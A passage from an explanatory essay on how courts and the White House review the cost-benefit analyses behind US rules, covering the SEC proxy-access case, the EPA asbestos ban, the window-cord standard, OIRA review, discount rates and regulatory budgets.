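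The SEC had better evidence available. The Chamber of Commerce had told it that recent contests had cost $4 million to $14 million at larger companies and $800,000 to $3 million at smaller ones. Of the 51 companies in the SEC's estimate, 45 were ordinary companies rather than investment funds. Multiplying 45 by the lowest and highest of these costs gives $36 million to $630 million a year. That range is very wide and assumes that every nomination leads to a full contest, but it would have answered the objection. The D.C. Circuit later excused rough estimates in the window-blind case, but here the SEC had not even tried to "hazard a guess".

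The SEC had also played down some costs, such as distraction for managers, reasoning that they came from shareholders' existing right under state law to nominate directors. But it credited the rule with the benefits of using that right more often. It should have measured both the costs and the benefits by comparing what would happen with the rule to what would happen without it. Ginsburg had corrected the same mistake in 2005, and the SEC could have avoided it without any data.

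The SEC predicted that its rule would improve boards, but commenters had submitted many studies suggesting that dissident directors do not help companies. In one, companies where dissidents won seats did 19% to 40% worse than their peers over the next two years. The SEC discounted these studies because of their methods and relied on two more favorable ones, although it conceded that one of the two was difficult to interpret. The court found the two "relatively unpersuasive" and held that mixed evidence could not support the SEC's prediction.

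This is the weakest part of the opinion. Dissidents tend to target companies that are already in trouble, so poor results afterwards do not show that the new directors did harm. In 2005 the same court had let the SEC dismiss an industry study in a footnote, citing the "extreme degree of deference" that judges owe an agency assessing technical data. Kraus and Raso go through the main economics papers in the record and argue that the court's criticism was unfounded under any standard of review.

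Little better evidence on this question existed in 2010, because all the studies were about other ways of getting dissidents onto boards. The lawsuit later provided some, because it led the SEC to suspend the rule unexpectedly in October 2010. *Does Shareholder Proxy Access Improve Firm Value?* (2013), by Becker, Bergstresser and Subramanian, found that the shares of the companies most exposed to the rule then fell relative to others, which suggests that investors had expected the rule to help. Studies of other announcements about proxy access found the opposite.

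Business groups warned that union and state pension funds would threaten to nominate directors to win concessions that had nothing to do with share value, such as better benefits for union members. The SEC replied that only long-term holders could use the rule and that disclosure would alert other shareholders to a nominator's narrow interests. The court held that the SEC had avoided the issue, since a threat can cost a company money even if the nominee loses or never runs.

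Neither side had much evidence. The business groups relied partly on a law review article in which a Delaware judge gave his opinion of what motivates such funds. The court required the SEC to support its predictions with evidence, but it also required the SEC to respond seriously to commenters' predictions that were merely plausible. Opponents of a rule can therefore create work for an agency, and grounds for a lawsuit, by describing a harm that nobody has measured.

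The court discussed the rule's application to mutual funds separately so that the SEC would not repeat its mistakes. One firm usually manages a whole family of funds, and in a survey 81% of families had a single board for all their funds. A director elected by one fund's shareholders would have no duty to the other funds, so the board might have to hold separate meetings. The SEC suggested confidentiality agreements but offered no evidence that they would work. It also observed that the extra costs would arise only if a shareholder's nominee won. Judge Ginsburg called that an "unutterably mindless" reason for applying the rule to funds, because it amounted to saying that the rule would be harmless if it failed.

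The SEC had also justified including funds in the rule by pointing to their boards' important duties, such as approving the manager's contract, but it did not consider that the statute already required shareholders to approve that contract. The SEC estimated that only six funds a year would receive nominations, so it could have exempted funds and lost very little.

The court did not say which of these faults would have been enough on its own to vacate the rule, so an agency reading the opinion cannot tell how much faulty analysis the judges would have tolerated.

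### What the SEC did next

The SEC did not ask the full court or the Supreme Court to review the decision, and it never proposed Rule 14a-11 again. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2011) noted that this was the first time a court had struck down a rule made under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled financial regulation after the banking crisis.

A companion change, which let shareholders propose a similar procedure at an individual company and put it to a vote, survived because nobody had challenged it. From 2014, New York City's pension funds and other investors used it to campaign company by company, and most large US companies adopted bylaws with the same 3% and three-year thresholds. Shareholders have hardly ever used these bylaws to nominate anyone. Neither the disruption business groups predicted nor the improvement in boards the SEC predicted came about. The bylaws usually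 limit how many shareholders may combine their holdings, so they are not a perfect test of the federal rule.

In March 2012 the SEC's lawyers and economists issued guidance on economic analysis, which the agency's chief economist described in a speech, *The Expanded Role of Economists in SEC Rulemaking* (Lewis, 2012). Staff must identify why a rule is needed, define the baseline, set out reasonable alternatives, and assess the costs and benefits of the rule and its main alternatives. They must quantify these effects where they reasonably can and explain why when they cannot. The steps closely follow the court's complaints. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce report (2013) traces the baseline requirement to the annuity case.

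The guidance also brought economists in before the lawyers started drafting. Lewis had more than 35 economists with doctorates and was hiring more. In one example he gave, the SEC had to decide how much trading in credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's default, would make a firm a regulated dealer. His staff analyzed the transactions and found that a $3 billion threshold would still cover at least 98% of dealing, and the SEC published the analysis for comment. Because costs are often easier to quantify than benefits, he also wanted staff to list every important effect in words before putting numbers on any of them.

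The SEC's *Economic Analysis* page, last updated in 2024, says that staff must follow the guidance but that the guidance gives nobody a right to sue. This disclaimer gives the agency very little protection in practice, because a challenger can sue under the 1996 statute instead.

### Critics and defenders

Most of the academic response was hostile. Cox and Baucom, in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2012), argued that the court had taken a role that Congress never gave it. The 1996 provision requires the SEC to "consider" certain effects, and they found no sign that Congress meant it to make judges examine SEC rules more strictly. A *Harvard Law Review* comment from the same year, quoted by Hayden and Bodie, concluded that the court's standard "all but bars contested reforms".

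Kraus and Raso agree that the court imposed a heavy burden of proof on the SEC without admitting it. They do not expect the SEC to explain itself as coherently as an agency with a single head, because its commissioners come from both parties, bargain over rules and often split. Dissenting commissioners can also help a challenger. In the mutual fund case, the court relied on an alternative that two dissenters had raised, and in the proxy case it cited the two commissioners who had voted against the rule.

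Hayden and Bodie object to the court's economics. They argue that every contested election costs money and distracts the people in office, and that the court counted those routine costs but ignored what shareholders gain from being able to remove bad directors. They accept that people can reasonably disagree about the rule, but they object that the court took management's side in a policy debate and called the other side arbitrary.

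Jill Fisch, a law professor, thought the rule was badly designed but doubted the court's diagnosis. In *The Long Road Back* (2012), she argued that the rule's flaws probably did not come from poor cost-benefit analysis, and that hiring economists would probably not fix the weaknesses in how the SEC makes rules.

Defenders of strict review argue that financial regulators had been deciding first and writing up the economics afterwards, and would have continued unless a court stopped them. Masur and Posner, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (2018), argue that judges can review these analyses and should generally expect agencies to produce them. A judge needs no training in economics to notice that an agency has left out a large cost or used two different forecasts, and a quantified analysis gives the judge specific figures to check.

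Some evidence suggests that losing in court changed the SEC's work. *Improvements in SEC Economic Analysis since Business Roundtable* (Ellig 2016) compared seven rules from after the 2012 guidance with a set from before it. The Mercatus Center, the market-oriented research institute that published the study, scores rules from zero to five on each of six criteria, such as how well the agency analyzed alternatives. Ellig treated the defeats as a natural experiment, because they had largely surprised the SEC, and found a substantial improvement.

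The improvement is probably real, but it is hard to say how much the court caused. Members of Congress and inspectors general were pressing financial regulators on the same subject, and Kraus and Raso say the guidance drew together reforms the SEC had begun long before 2011. The scores also measure the quality of the written analysis, not whether investors ended up with better rules. When Kraus and Raso wrote, every challenge based on the 1996 provision had succeeded and the SEC had not re-proposed any of the canceled rules, so any improvement from court review had been limited to later rules.

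The decision's defenders have the stronger argument on the proxy rule's inconsistent forecasts and campaign costs, which the SEC could have handled better with information it already had. But the court demanded more certainty than the subject allowed on the studies and the pension funds, and there the critics have the stronger argument. This difference matters for rules against new or rare dangers, because an agency can always correct an inconsistency but may have no way to get data on something that has not happened yet.

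### Stricter and more lenient courts

Later decisions have been less uniform. In 2012, for-profit colleges relied heavily on the proxy case to challenge Education Department rules, but the D.C. Circuit called that case "easily distinguishable".

A closer test came in *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), a challenge to a rule requiring mutual funds that trade heavily in derivatives to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator. The CFTC's statute requires it to evaluate costs and benefits, and is more explicit than the SEC's. The fund industry argued that the SEC already regulated these funds and that the CFTC had not put a value on the benefits of a second layer of regulation. A similar argument about existing protections had succeeded in the proxy case, but the D.C. Circuit upheld this rule because the CFTC had addressed the overlap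 and explained what it expected to gain. The court added that the law does not require agencies to "measure the immeasurable".

The court took the same approach in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014), about a rule requiring companies to report whether their products contain minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC estimated the initial cost at $3 billion to $4 billion and said that it could not quantify the humanitarian benefit. The court accepted this because Congress had ordered the SEC to write the rule and had already decided that it would do some good. Congress had only permitted the proxy rule in *Business Roundtable*, so the SEC had to justify having one at all. The court did strike down part of the minerals rule, but on free-speech grounds.

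These cases suggest that an agency is much safer if it admits that it cannot quantify an effect and explains why. But that defense can fail if a commenter proposes a way to quantify the effect. In 2023 the SEC required companies to disclose more about buybacks of their own shares, and said that it lacked the data to quantify many of the effects. The Chamber of Commerce had suggested methods and sources. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit held that the SEC had not properly answered those comments or shown that the abusive buybacks it feared were a genuine problem. The court gave the SEC 30 days to fix the analysis, refused its request for more time, and struck down the rule in December.

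Two decisions in the summer of 2025 extended the duty to keep an economic analysis complete and up to date. In July, the Eleventh Circuit canceled the SEC's 2023 plan for funding the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that lets regulators trace orders and trades in US stocks and options. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a trade association had challenged the plan. The court ruled against the SEC partly because the agency had relied on a 2016 analysis even though the system had since become far more expensive. It also found that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass all of their costs on to brokers.

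In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit decided *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*, which concerned two rules with overlapping subjects. One required reports on loans of securities, and the other required large investors to report short sales, in which an investor borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. The SEC had adopted both at one meeting in October 2023, about 75 minutes apart. It took the lending rule into account when it analyzed the short-sale rule, but left the short-sale rule out of its analysis of the lending rule because, it said, the short-sale rule was still only a proposal.

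Judge Wilson called this a "short-cutting fiction", since the SEC had plainly meant to adopt both. The SEC said that including each rule in the other's baseline would count the same effects twice. Wilson answered that the rules applied to different firms, so each rule's effect on the other could differ. He stressed that the holding was narrow and that agencies do not normally have to account for rules they have only proposed. Even so, an agency that adopts several related rules for an industry together but analyzes them one at a time now risks losing all of them.

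The decision was otherwise lenient. The court rejected every other challenge to the two rules, including an argument that the SEC should have used a less burdensome reporting system. Wilson wrote that even if the other system was better, the SEC only had to consider it and reasonably explain its choice. The court also left both rules in force because it saw a serious possibility that the SEC could justify them with a proper analysis.

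The SEC may not want to. The law firm Sidley pointed out that the two commissioners who voted against the rules in 2023 were by then in the majority, along with a new chairman, Paul Atkins. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Eyes Changes to Short Sale Rule After Hedge Funds' Court Win* (2025), Atkins told staff to evaluate the two rules and recommend changes, and the agency began to reassess the economic burden of the audit trail. The SEC cannot drop short-sale reporting on its own, because Congress ordered it in 2010. But the agency took 13 years to write the first version, and investors had barely begun reporting in January 2025 when the SEC suspended the requirement.

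## Product bans and safety standards that fell on their cost findings

The SEC cases concerned money, but faulty economic analysis has also led courts to strike down rules meant to prevent deaths, including a 1989 ban on asbestos and the 2022 standard for window-blind cords. In both cases, the judges accepted that the product was dangerous. But Congress had told each agency to weigh costs and choose the least burdensome rule that would adequately reduce the danger.

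### The asbestos ban

Manufacturers used asbestos, a heat-resistant fibrous mineral, in brakes, pipes, roofing and insulation. Breathing its dust can cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The EPA began work on a ban in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals. The agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1989 it prohibited almost all asbestos products in three stages ending in 1996. It expected the ban to prevent 202 deaths, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

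The Act let the EPA regulate a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but only with the "least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. It listed seven kinds of requirement, including bans, limits on particular uses, warning labels and record-keeping. Judge Smith (1991), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, ranked these by burden, with a total ban as the most burdensome. Before banning a product, the EPA had to start with the least burdensome option, work out the costs and benefits of each, and show that nothing milder than a ban would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

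The EPA had compared only two scenarios, one with no further regulation under the Act and one with no asbestos manufacturing. It considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. It rejected labels and stricter workplace limits without calculating how many lives they would save. It also declined to compare the ban with a workplace that used the best dust controls already available. The challengers said such controls could cut workers' exposure to asbestos from brakes by up to 90%. If they were right, a cheaper rule could have achieved much of what the EPA credited to the ban.

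The EPA replied that no other agency could deal with asbestos throughout a product's life, from the factory to repair and disposal. Smith accepted this as a reason to use the Act but still required the calculations. He also held that the EPA could not dismiss workplace limits by predicting that the government would enforce them badly. Assuming proper enforcement favors the milder option, because the analysis will overstate how many lives the limits save if many contractors ignore them, as the EPA believed.

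His reading of the list is also open to question. The last item lets the EPA make manufacturers replace or buy back a product, which could easily cost more than the warning labels listed several places higher. And an agency that must analyze every option for every product has a lot of work to do before it can ban anything, and a challenger needs to find only one gap in that analysis.

### Cost per life saved

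Dividing the ban's total cost by the 202 deaths gives about $2 million to $4 million per death prevented. But Smith looked at the products separately, and several of them were far more expensive:

| Product | Deaths prevented | Cost | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
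| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

The fractions are expected values, so 0.32 deaths means roughly a one-in-three chance of preventing a single death. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the ban would prevent, at a comparatively low cost, which made the ban's average cost per death prevented look low. Separating the products was reasonable because the EPA could have left shingles out of the ban without losing any of the benefit of banning brakes.

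Smith wrote that judges should not decide how much to spend on preventing a death. Yet he also wrote that the EPA's willingness to defend spending $23.7 million to save a third of a life showed that its economic review was "meaningless". He could hardly have reached that view without some maximum price in mind. He added that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the next 13 years, over twice as many as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. This comparison doesn't help much, because it leaves out the cost of preventing the toothpick deaths.

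The EPA also made its case look weaker by counting costs and benefits only up to the year 2000. It called any lives saved later "unquantified benefits" and relied on them to justify the most expensive bans, such as the one on pipe. Smith accepted that benefits an agency cannot measure may decide a close case, but the EPA could have measured many of these by extending its calculations. A 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after 2000. Counting later years would have added costs too, but it would probably have shown that the ban saved many more lives.

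### Discounting future deaths

Agencies discount future costs because money not spent today can earn a return. Discounting future deaths is more controversial, and the EPA presented results with and without it. Smith held that an agency that discounts costs should also discount deaths, and he accepted the EPA's rate of 3% a year.

This makes a large difference for a disease that develops slowly. Suppose a rule prevents an exposure this year that would have killed someone 30 years from now, and the agency uses a value of a statistical life of $10 million. At 3%, preventing that death is worth about $4.1 million today:

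$10,000,000 ÷ 1.03³⁰ ≈ $4,120,000

If the rule costs $6 million today, it passes a cost-benefit test only if the benefit is not discounted. At a 7% discount rate, the benefit would shrink to about $1.3 million.

The EPA had discounted lives only to the date of exposure. In the example, that date is this year, so the full $10 million would count. Smith said the EPA should have discounted to the date of injury, which would have brought its total below 148.

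The usual argument for discounting future lives is that agencies should treat lives and costs consistently. If they discount only costs, postponing any safety program makes it look better, because the cost falls while the number of lives saved stays the same, so an agency that followed this reasoning would never act. Opponents answer that someone who dies in 30 years loses as much as someone who dies now, and that nobody can invest a life and earn interest on it. The consistency argument is a good reason not to discount costs alone, but it does not settle which rate to use. Whatever the rate, discounting most weakens the case for rules on slow hazards such as asbestos, and matters much less for rules on blind cords, which can strangle a child within minutes.

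### Dangerous substitutes

When a government bans a product, people use something else, which may also be dangerous. The EPA had refused to assess the likely replacements for asbestos, even those it knew could cause cancer. The court's objection to this refusal was the best-founded part of its decision.

Smith thought the EPA had done its most impressive work on brakes, and said he would have been tempted to uphold that ban if the challengers had disputed only the numbers. But an engineering study that the EPA had commissioned found that safe replacements might not be available for cars already on the road, whose brakes were designed for asbestos. One of its authors predicted that extra deaths from skidding would outweigh the health benefits. The EPA answered that the government's highway safety agency would soon regulate the new brakes, but this did not show that they would work. The evidence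 for safe replacements was much better for new cars, since nearly all of them already had asbestos-free disc brakes.

Plastic pipe was the most likely replacement for asbestos pipe, and factories make it from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. The EPA conceded that making either kind of pipe might carry a similar risk for an individual. Smith compared the few lives the pipe ban would save with an estimate of up to 20 deaths a year from vinyl chloride plants. That comparison is unfair to the EPA because the estimate covered the plants' existing production, not the extra pipe a ban would require, and strict controls might have cut the deaths to one a year.

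The court required the EPA to compare the risks of a product and its substitute once a challenger submits credible evidence that the substitute is harmful. A company that knows its competitors' products well can supply such evidence more easily than the agency can. The EPA does not have to find and test every possible substitute itself.

### After the asbestos decision

The court canceled most of the ban. It let the EPA keep prohibiting new uses of asbestos and products that companies had already stopped making by July 1989. Within a week, environmentalists said the decision proved the Act inadequate, according to a news report cited by Nakayama (1992).

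The EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under the Act, and Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the law a dead letter. Congress removed the "least burdensome" wording in 2016, and the EPA adopted a narrower asbestos ban in 2024.

The court indicated that it might still uphold a ban on asbestos brakes for new cars if the EPA first showed that milder measures would not be enough. But the EPA had spent ten years on a rule against one of the best-studied carcinogens, and the court struck down most of it. For a less familiar chemical, the agency would have had weaker evidence and the same alternatives to evaluate.

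### The findings for window cords

The Consumer Product Safety Commission faced similar duties when it wrote its standard for custom window coverings. Besides finding that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome rule would do, it had to make two other findings, which Pan lists. One was that both the rule and its effective date were reasonably needed to deal with an unreasonable risk of injury. The other was that the industry's voluntary standard was unlikely to reduce the risk adequately, or that companies were unlikely to comply with it. (Congress has exempted cribs and other durable infant products from the cost findings.)

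The Commission estimated the rule's benefits at $23 million a year, almost all from preventing deaths. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022), its staff estimated that window-covering cords killed 6.8 children a year, a loss of $71.4 million at $10.5 million per statistical life. Nonfatal injuries added about $500,000. The staff attributed 44% of the total to custom products, then adjusted for how many the industry sold, how long they lasted and how well the rule would work.

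The Commission estimated that the rule would cost $54.4 million to $129 million a year, exceeding its estimated benefits by $31 million to $106 million. It still found the relationship between costs and benefits reasonable, because the usual injury was the death of a child and each household would pay little. Using its low cost estimate, it put the net cost for a house with 12 vinyl or metal blinds at about $24 every ten years. The same calculation for the most expensive type of shade gave about $219.

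The staff also valued a child's life at $31.5 million, three times the usual figure, and reported that benefits would then exceed costs by $14.3 million. That result holds only at the low cost estimate. Tripling the value raises the benefits to about $69 million, still about $60 million below the high cost estimate.

The court did not object to the shortfall itself. A "reasonable relationship" evidently allows an agency to adopt some rules whose measured costs exceed their measured benefits, although the court didn't say how large the gap can be.

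Unlike the EPA in 1989, the Commission had also estimated the costs and benefits of milder options. Adopting the industry's draft 2022 standard would have cost $32 million to $72.5 million a year and produced $9.6 million in benefits, a worse ratio than that of the Commission's own rule. A rule covering only vertical blinds, curtains and drapes would have had net benefits of $7.8 million, but it would not have addressed most of the deaths.

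### Faults in the window-cord rule

The Commission compiled its list of 209 deaths and near misses from sources such as newspaper clippings, death certificates and hospital reports. The rule covered only custom products, but in 123 cases the Commission could not tell whether the product was stock or custom. Manufacturers might have recognized their own products if they had seen the incident reports. The Commission said it had withheld the reports to protect the families' privacy. Pan answered that the Commission could have removed the sensitive details and published the rest.

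The Commission also erred on prices. Commenters had repeatedly told it that it was using stock prices for custom products, and one had supplied much higher averages. The Commission neither used those averages nor explained why it would not. It could have argued, for example, that a cordless mechanism does not cost ten times as much on a $500 shade as on a $50 one, but it had calculated costs as a percentage of price and never made that argument. The court also found arithmetic mistakes, including a table that gave 54.4% of 134,867 shipments as zero.

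The 180-day deadline is the statute's default, and the Commission may extend it for good cause. Its own staff had recommended one or two years, because old blinds stay in homes for so long that a delay would cost very little in safety. The Commission gave several reasons for refusing, and the court rejected all of them:

- It said that more time would not materially reduce the rule's total cost, which did not answer the concern that some products would become unavailable.
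- It said that makers of stock blinds had already solved the problem, but commenters had explained that some cordless systems could not handle the size and weight of custom products.
- It pointed to Canada's similar rule, which measures a cord at rest, while the American rule also measured it when pulled.
- It said that companies had known about the proposal for at least a year, but a company doesn't have to comply with a proposal.

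The manufacturers lost on several other points. The court held that the Commission did not have to analyze the industry's 2022 standard in its proposal, since the industry had not finished writing it, and that the cost-benefit analysis could change between the proposal and the final rule. It also rejected arguments that the Commission had ignored commercial buyers, underestimated industrywide costs and blamed custom products for too many accidents. (The Commission had assigned them more than 40% of accidents, though they made up 20% of the coverings in use.)

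The court rejected the claim that the voluntary standard was good enough. The Commission had found that buyers could remove or fail to install the devices that hold looped cords tight, and that some children had been injured even where a device was in place. The judges did not rule on the manufacturers' argument that limits on the president's power to remove commissioners were unconstitutional.

### Who has the data

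Manufacturers know their prices, the cost of their parts and how long a redesign takes, but the Commission had to infer these from retail catalogs and public comments. It also had to predict how many children would die without the rule, using incomplete records of past accidents. The EPA's task was harder because asbestos diseases can appear decades after exposure. To fill gaps in its data, the EPA estimated workers' exposure from similar activities, and these estimates accounted for about 80% of the expected benefit of banning gaskets. The agency adopted this method after the hearings had closed, and the court faulted it for giving the challengers no chance to respond.

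A company can point to a specific price that the agency got wrong, but the agency can seldom identify anyone whose life its rule would save. This imbalance does not excuse errors like those in the window-cord analysis, which the Commission could have corrected with information it already had. But a company can often choose how much of its cost data to disclose, and the agency must still produce an estimate that a court will uphold.

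Industry forecasts can also be wrong. After the 2018 voluntary standard eliminated hazardous cords on stock blinds, sales rose even though some prices doubled, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Courts will rarely check a company's cost prediction against the true cost, because if a court strikes down the rule, nobody has to comply and the true cost is never known.

### Corded blinds after the ruling

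The industry's stricter standard took effect on June 1, 2024. It eliminates free-hanging cords on custom products and bans continuous loops on blinds with horizontal slats, according to the Window Covering Safety Council's *Revised ANSI/WCMA Window Covering Safety Standard Goes into Effect* (2024). The manufacturers' association called it the strongest standard in the world and expected the vast majority of custom coverings to be cordless. The association first presented the revisions in January 2022, the month the Commission proposed its rule, so the threat of regulation may have helped prompt them.

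The new standard still allows continuous loops with tension devices on other custom products. It also lets a retractable cord extend 36 inches, up from 12 in the canceled rule. The Commission had estimated that the draft of the standard would leave up to 87 of the 209 recorded incidents unaddressed and provide less than half the benefits of the Commission's rule.

In October 2023, the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed finishing its work on window coverings, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Voluntary Window Covering Safety Standard Fails to Protect Children* (2023). As of September 2026, a copy of the federal code still included the Commission text that the court had canceled, with no replacement. A separate 2022 rule on stock blinds and inner cords was not part of the case.

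Advocates blame the industry for the continuing deaths. The Consumer Federation of America pointed to a two-year-old who died in July 2023, while the lawsuit was pending. The canceled rule would probably not have prevented that death, because it applied only to products made after May 30, 2023. The industry's standard also covers only new products, and households replace custom blinds about once a decade. The Window Covering Safety Council's *National Survey Finds Parents Aware of At-Home Dangers* (2026) reports that nearly three in four parents surveyed had not replaced their corded window coverings with cordless ones.

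## White House cost-benefit review under executive orders

When the SEC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission lost their cases, no outside office could have rejected their analyses before the courts did. Since 1981, presidents have required most other agencies to send important draft rules, with a cost-benefit analysis, to OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office. Many of the analyses that companies later challenge in court were written for this review. OIRA can also block a safety rule before it reaches a court.

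### A draft rule at OIRA

An agency normally sends its draft to OIRA twice, before publishing the proposal and again before publishing the final rule. OIRA's staff check the analysis and pass the draft to other agencies and White House offices for comment. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, told Alabama Public Radio (2025) that it has to "wear the black hat". Outside groups can ask for a meeting. For example, OIRA received a draft on fees for foreign students' work authorization on August 20, 2026. The draft's public entry, *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review*, has a link for requesting a meeting but does not include the draft.

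Most drafts eventually get through, often with changes. OIRA completed 450 reviews in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. It can also return a draft to the agency, as it did in September 2011 with an EPA rule that would have tightened the national limit on ozone. President Obama had asked the agency to withdraw the rule, citing the burden of regulation on a recovering economy. He relied on a reason that industry could not have used in court, because *Whitman* barred the EPA from considering that burden when it set the limit.

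A draft can also wait at OIRA for years. Executive Order 12866 gives OIRA 90 days for review, but the head of the agency can request an extension, and the order sets no limit on its length. In February 2011 the Labor Department sent OIRA a proposal to protect workers from silica dust, which scars the lungs. OIRA took two and a half years to release it. The department estimated that the final rule, issued in 2016, would save more than 600 lives a year.

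### From Reagan's order to Trump's

| Order | President and year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 12291 | Reagan, 1981 | Required cost-benefit analysis of major rules and White House review |
| 12866 | Clinton, 1993 | Replaced Reagan's order, set the 90-day limit and made more of the process public |
| 13563 | Obama, 2011 | Reaffirmed Clinton's order, let agencies consider fairness and human dignity, and told them to re-examine old rules |
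| 14094 | Biden, 2023 | Raised the threshold for the fullest analysis from $100 million to $200 million a year (revoked in January 2025) |
| 14192 | Trump, 2025 | Required agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for each new one, and capped total new costs |
| 14215 | Trump, 2025 | Extended OIRA review to independent agencies |

Reagan's order required a regulation's benefits to outweigh its costs, to the extent the law allowed. Clinton's order, which still governs the process, requires only that the benefits justify the costs. It also requires agencies to consider effects that are hard to quantify. An agency can therefore defend a rule whose measured costs exceed its measured benefits, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission tried to do with window blinds.

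The biggest change for independent agencies came in February 2025, when Executive Order 14215 required them to submit their significant rules to OIRA before publication (White House, 2025). In May 2025, OIRA finished reviewing a proposal from the Federal Communications Commission, the first it had reviewed from that agency since 1982 (Ballotpedia).

An OIRA economist might well have noticed that the SEC's proxy rule used two different forecasts, and the SEC could have fixed the problem before anyone sued. But the same review lets a president stop a rule that an independent agency's members have voted for. Graham Owens of Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for less regulation, welcomes the change. In *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, Owens credits two independent agencies with cutting regulatory costs by $4.6 billion in fiscal 2025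 and wants Congress to make the review permanent.

### How the analysis reaches a court

Each of these orders contains a disclaimer that it creates no enforceable rights, and courts have generally respected it. In *Michigan v. Thomas* (1986), the Sixth Circuit refused to consider a claim that the EPA had ignored Reagan's order. Courts will act, however, when White House review conflicts with a statute. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), a federal judge in Washington ruled that the White House had exceeded its authority by holding up EPA rules on hazardous-waste tanks past a deadline set by Congress. Workers waiting for the silica rule could not make the same argument, because Congress had set no deadline for it.

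The analysis itself is easier to attack, because it is in the rulemaking record and a challenger can quote its weaknesses without claiming that anyone violated an executive order. In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), a case about lead paint, the D.C. Circuit confirmed that a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can invalidate a rule if the agency relied on that analysis. The builders lost because the court found no such flaw.

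How much the agency relied on the analysis therefore matters. In *Michigan v. EPA*, the analysis could not save the mercury rule because the EPA had said it did not rely on the analysis. An agency that cites its analysis as a reason for a rule can use it to defend the rule, but opponents can then challenge the rule by attacking the analysis.

Public-interest groups can use the same method. In 2006 the Transportation Department set fuel-economy standards for light trucks after comparing costs and benefits in dollars, but it gave no value to reductions in carbon dioxide because estimates varied widely. States and environmental groups sued. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the Ninth Circuit agreed that the estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

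Two 2020 decisions about one rule show how far judges can differ on what a good analysis contains. In 2016 the Interior Department limited the methane that oil and gas companies could vent or burn off on public land. The Trump administration repealed most of the limits in 2018, using a new estimate of methane's harm that left out damage abroad. In July 2020 a federal judge in California threw out the repeal, partly because that estimate was arbitrary. In October a judge in Wyoming freed companies from the limits by throwing out the original rule, partly because the department had not assessed domestic costs and benefits separately.

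### Discount rates and Circular A-4

OIRA's parent, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issues instructions for the analysis, called Circular A-4. The methods OMB chooses can decide whether a rule passes. In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to present results at discount rates of 3% and 7%. The 2023 version replaced both with a default of 2%. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, that rate fell gradually to 1.1% for effects in the distant future.

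At 2%, the $10 million benefit 30 years away in the asbestos example would be worth about $5.5 million today, rather than $4.1 million at 3%. The rate matters more the further away the benefit is. Preventing a death a century from now is worth about $1.4 million today at a constant 2% but less than $12,000 at 7%. A rule against a slow or distant danger is therefore much easier to justify under the 2023 version.

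The revised Circular A-4 had little time to affect rules. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. The 2003 version now applies again. Executive Order 14192 had ordered the switch, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, an article by EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data.

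Economists have good reasons to disagree about the discount rate. The 7% figure was meant to reflect the return on private investment, which a rule may displace, while lower rates reflect how people trade present consumption for future consumption. A court reviewing a rule will usually accept the rate in OMB's current circular if the agency explains it, so a new administration can shrink the estimated benefits of a long-term safety rule by raising the rate, without new evidence about the danger.

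### A budget that counts costs

Executive Order 14192 adds a test that does not count a rule's benefits. Under OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), an agency issuing a new regulation in fiscal 2025 had to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and the total cost of its new regulations, minus savings from repeals, had to be well below zero. From fiscal 2026, OMB gives each agency an annual cost allowance. The order (White House, 2025) bars any regulation that would exceed the allowance unless the law requires the regulation or OMB's director approves it in writing.

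Suppose a safety rule costs manufacturers $50 million a year and prevents $500 million a year in injuries. It easily passes a cost-benefit test, but the regulatory budget counts it as $50 million of new cost, which the agency must offset with savings elsewhere. Repealing the rule would earn the agency a $50 million credit, even though the public would bear $500 million a year in additional injuries. Executive Order 12866 still applies, so a new rule has to pass the cost-benefit test and also fit within the budget.

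Supporters of regulatory budgets can fairly point out that old rules pile up and that agencies rarely review them. A ministry's spending budget also leaves out the value of its schools or roads, and it still makes the ministry set priorities. But a spending budget normally starts above zero, while a regulatory budget that starts below zero can block a rule that everyone agrees is worthwhile.

The first year's results depended heavily on what the White House chose to count. It reported 129 deregulatory actions for every new regulation and savings of $211.8 billion. *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, found that the ratio counted 646 deregulatory actions of any size but only the five new rules that qualified as significant. Only 218 of the 646 actions changed the federal code. The rest were items such as guidance documents and policy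 letters.

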